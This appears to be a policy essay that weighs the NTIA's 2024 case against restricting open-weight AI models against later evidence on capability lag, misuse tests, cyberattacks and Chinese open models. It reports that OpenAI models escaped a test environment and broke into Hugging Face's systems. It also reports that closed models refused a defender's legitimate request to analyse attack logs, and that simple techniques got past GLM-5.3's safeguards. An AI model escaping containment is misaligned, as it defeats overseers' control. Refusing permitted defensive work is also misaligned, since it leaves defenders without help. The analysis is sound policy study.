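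The method has a more basic weakness when no closed model shows a dangerous ability first. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that most biological design tools are open models from academic laboratories. A dangerous ability could therefore appear first in a public model. Someone could also fine-tune public weights on specialized data and produce an ability that no closed model has shown. NTIA's social indicators, such as the availability of materials, would help somewhat in these cases, but they can't reveal what an untested model can do. Tests before release could, so they matter more to NTIA's plan than the report's brief treatment of them suggests.

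### Federal policy after the report

The Commerce Department came close to following NTIA's advice in January 2025, when its Bureau of Industry and Security published an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not restrict published weights, because the bureau judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the controls. This exemption resembles NTIA's third condition, since both rest on the idea that there is little point in restricting a capability anyone can already download.

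President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the export rule appeared in the Federal Register. The revocation removed the basis for the order's reporting requirements, which NTIA had counted among the government's first steps toward better evidence. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Open-weight developers gained little directly, because the rule had not restricted their releases.

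The Trump administration went further than NTIA in promoting openness. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encourages open-weight models for their value to innovation, research and American influence abroad. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers, and calls for NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The plan sets no thresholds at which the government would consider restricting weights.

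It did keep part of the monitoring that NTIA had recommended, by asking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. NTIA had expected testing by the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, to provide early warnings about open models.

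## What open-weight models have shown since 2024

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation now tests leading Chinese open-weight models and publishes the results, and researchers elsewhere do similar work. Their findings and reports of actual attacks can be used to check the factual premises of the 2024 case against restrictions. Opponents of restrictions argued that the government could safely wait for evidence and that public weights added little risk while helping defenders and researchers. They also argued that limits on American developers would achieve little, and that openness supported the American lead in AI.

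### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it measured the time since the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

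The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This standard is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open model's original score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By the stricter standard, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release, because it had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. The lag then grows each day until someone publishes a better open model.

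Other tests give longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical report had rated the model more highly, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement, since developers can tune a model to do well on public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch thinks its own estimate may be too low for this reason.

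*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also ran models ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Nobody was defending the network, so the test is weak evidence about attacks on an alert company.

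CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in hacking ability and one from December 2025 in overall ability. In October, Epoch AI's Barry put the cyber lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, while commenters in 2024 had guessed anything from six months to a year and a half. The commenters may have been measuring something else, since Epoch's method gives an average lag of only three months from January 2023 to October 2025. On hacking, though, open models may have been catching up, since AISI measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

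Whatever the trend, a lag of four to eight months is shorter than the time the government took just to prepare its advice in 2024. This weakens the premise that the government can wait until a danger appears in closed models and still restrict open ones in time.

Closed models have been more useful as early warnings for people who repair software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks entirely by itself. It gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

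By late September the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Defenders thus had about five months' warning, in which they could fix a lot of software, though that is very little time to make a rule.

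An average lag also doesn't guarantee a warning about any particular danger. AISI cautioned that its results on hacking do not carry over to other abilities. Closed labs sometimes keep their best models to themselves, so a government without access learns late what the most advanced models can do. This is a good argument for the audits of closed models that NTIA proposed.

### Experiments on misuse and safeguards

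Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how much harm a determined attacker could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with closed models and other open-weight models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High", the capability level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*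 (2025).

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss comes close to the test NTIA had proposed, because it compares a planned release with both closed models and weights already online. The result supports the premise that publishing gpt-oss in August 2025 would add little risk. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and test scores don't show whether someone could carry out a real attack.

The comparison also became outdated quickly. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3, while Kimi K2.6, published less than nine months after gpt-oss, scores 151.6. A finding about gpt-oss is therefore no longer much reassurance about the best open-weight models, although the index measures general ability and doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 is more dangerous than o3 in biology.

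*Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines a precaution that developers can take when choosing training data. Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and, for some of them, removed material related to biological threats from the data. The models trained on filtered data lacked much of the dangerous knowledge but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also strongly resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training held up far less well.

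The study weakens a common argument that weights should be withheld because no safeguard can survive publication. A government could ask developers to filter their data and still let them publish, which would fit a risk-based approach.

Filtering has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models tested were also much smaller than today's best, and the results concern only biology. Hacking would probably be harder to filter out, because it depends on the same knowledge of software that programmers want a model to have.

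The later results on hacking are less reassuring than those for gpt-oss. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. In another experiment, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

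The evidence from 2026 weakens the premise that public weights add little hacking risk. A closed model may be equally capable, but its developer can monitor and block users. The question is still undecided for biology. The gpt-oss result was reassuring but is now old, and filtering protects only models whose developers choose to use it.

### Attacks and defense outside the laboratory

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. It said attackers were using automated frameworks, originally designed to test an organization's defenses, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer illicit access to models through a programming interface. The frameworks searched faster and more exhaustively than human attackers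 without such tools, and were cheap to run at scale.

The NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

People on either side of the debate could cite this report. If the attacks are familiar and preventable, better security seems more sensible than restrictions on weights. But an old kind of attack can do more harm when it becomes cheaper and more frequent, and many organizations don't follow good security practice. The NCSC said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organizations had previously tolerated.

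The report can't show how much of the rise is due to open weights, because Martin's account gives no count of attacks and doesn't separate those that used open models from those that used resold access. Withholding weights would have prevented little if attackers could easily switch to a reseller, but it might have prevented a lot if resellers are expensive or easy to shut down.

In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described breaches of several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Citing public reports, the committees said the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence that criminals use open-weight models than that they need them, so the premise that open weights add little harm in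 practice remains undecided.

Measuring the benefits poses a similar problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyze the attack logs, but commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The company ran open models on its own machines instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies one of them as GLM-5.2.

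This is good evidence that open weights in particular have a benefit, because the closed alternative failed when a defender needed it. But it is only one incident, and closed developers could fix part of the problem by giving trusted defenders access with fewer refusals.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, said the model had discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in independent tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, the earlier GLM-5.2 was on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities.

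Defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities although nobody had published its weights. A capable model can clearly help defenders, but it is harder to tell how much more it helps when everyone can download it. One possible advantage of open weights is price. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models in its comparison. The lower price could help small criminal groups as well as small hospitals.

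The benefit to research is easier to establish, since some safety research requires direct access to weights. AISI says this includes part of its own work. The evidence supports the premise that openness helps researchers and some defenders. It doesn't show whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, because these sources don't measure both on the same scale.

### Chinese supply and the American lead

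The best open-weight models are now Chinese. After testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the global open-weight frontier. Luong (2026) reported to a US government commission in *Two Loops* that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the largest such family there. Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known open weights in 2024, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through a programming interface.

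This supports the claim that American restrictions alone would achieve little. Limits on American developers would not have kept GLM-5.3 off the internet, and stopping one Chinese company might not have helped much either. A month after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Moonshot had a model that was better at hacking, though still well short of the newest closed models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

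The claim is much weaker for a model that is ahead of anything Chinese labs have published. If Anthropic had put the weights of Mythos Preview online in April, attackers would have had them about five months before GLM-5.3. Restricting such a release would delay attackers by roughly the lag between open and closed models. Whether that delay counts as "little" depends on how defenders use it.

The United States may also have some influence over the supply of Chinese open models. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, a practice ITI's Flynn asked Congress to act against. If the committees are right, stronger protection for closed American models could slow the next Chinese open release. The committees also noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so the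 supply could shrink.

The Chinese advantage complicates the argument that openness secures an American lead. The US government never restricted the publication of weights, yet American companies lost first place among open-weight models, so permission to publish was evidently not enough to keep them ahead. The House committees examined American companies' use of Chinese models and found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative competitive on both price and performance. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper Chinese models.

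The United States still leads overall because its developers have the best closed models. But if widely used open models give a country influence, as supporters of openness told NTIA, much of that influence now goes to China. The evidence weakens the premise that leaving developers free to publish is enough to secure an American lead.

Restrictions would not necessarily help, since they would leave people even fewer American models to choose from. Supporters of openness can reasonably argue that American companies should publish more. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI signed the July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights the weekend after its release, although both still offered mostly closed models. It is unclear whether American companies will publish models good enough to win users back, and that depends at least as much on their business plans as on federal rules.
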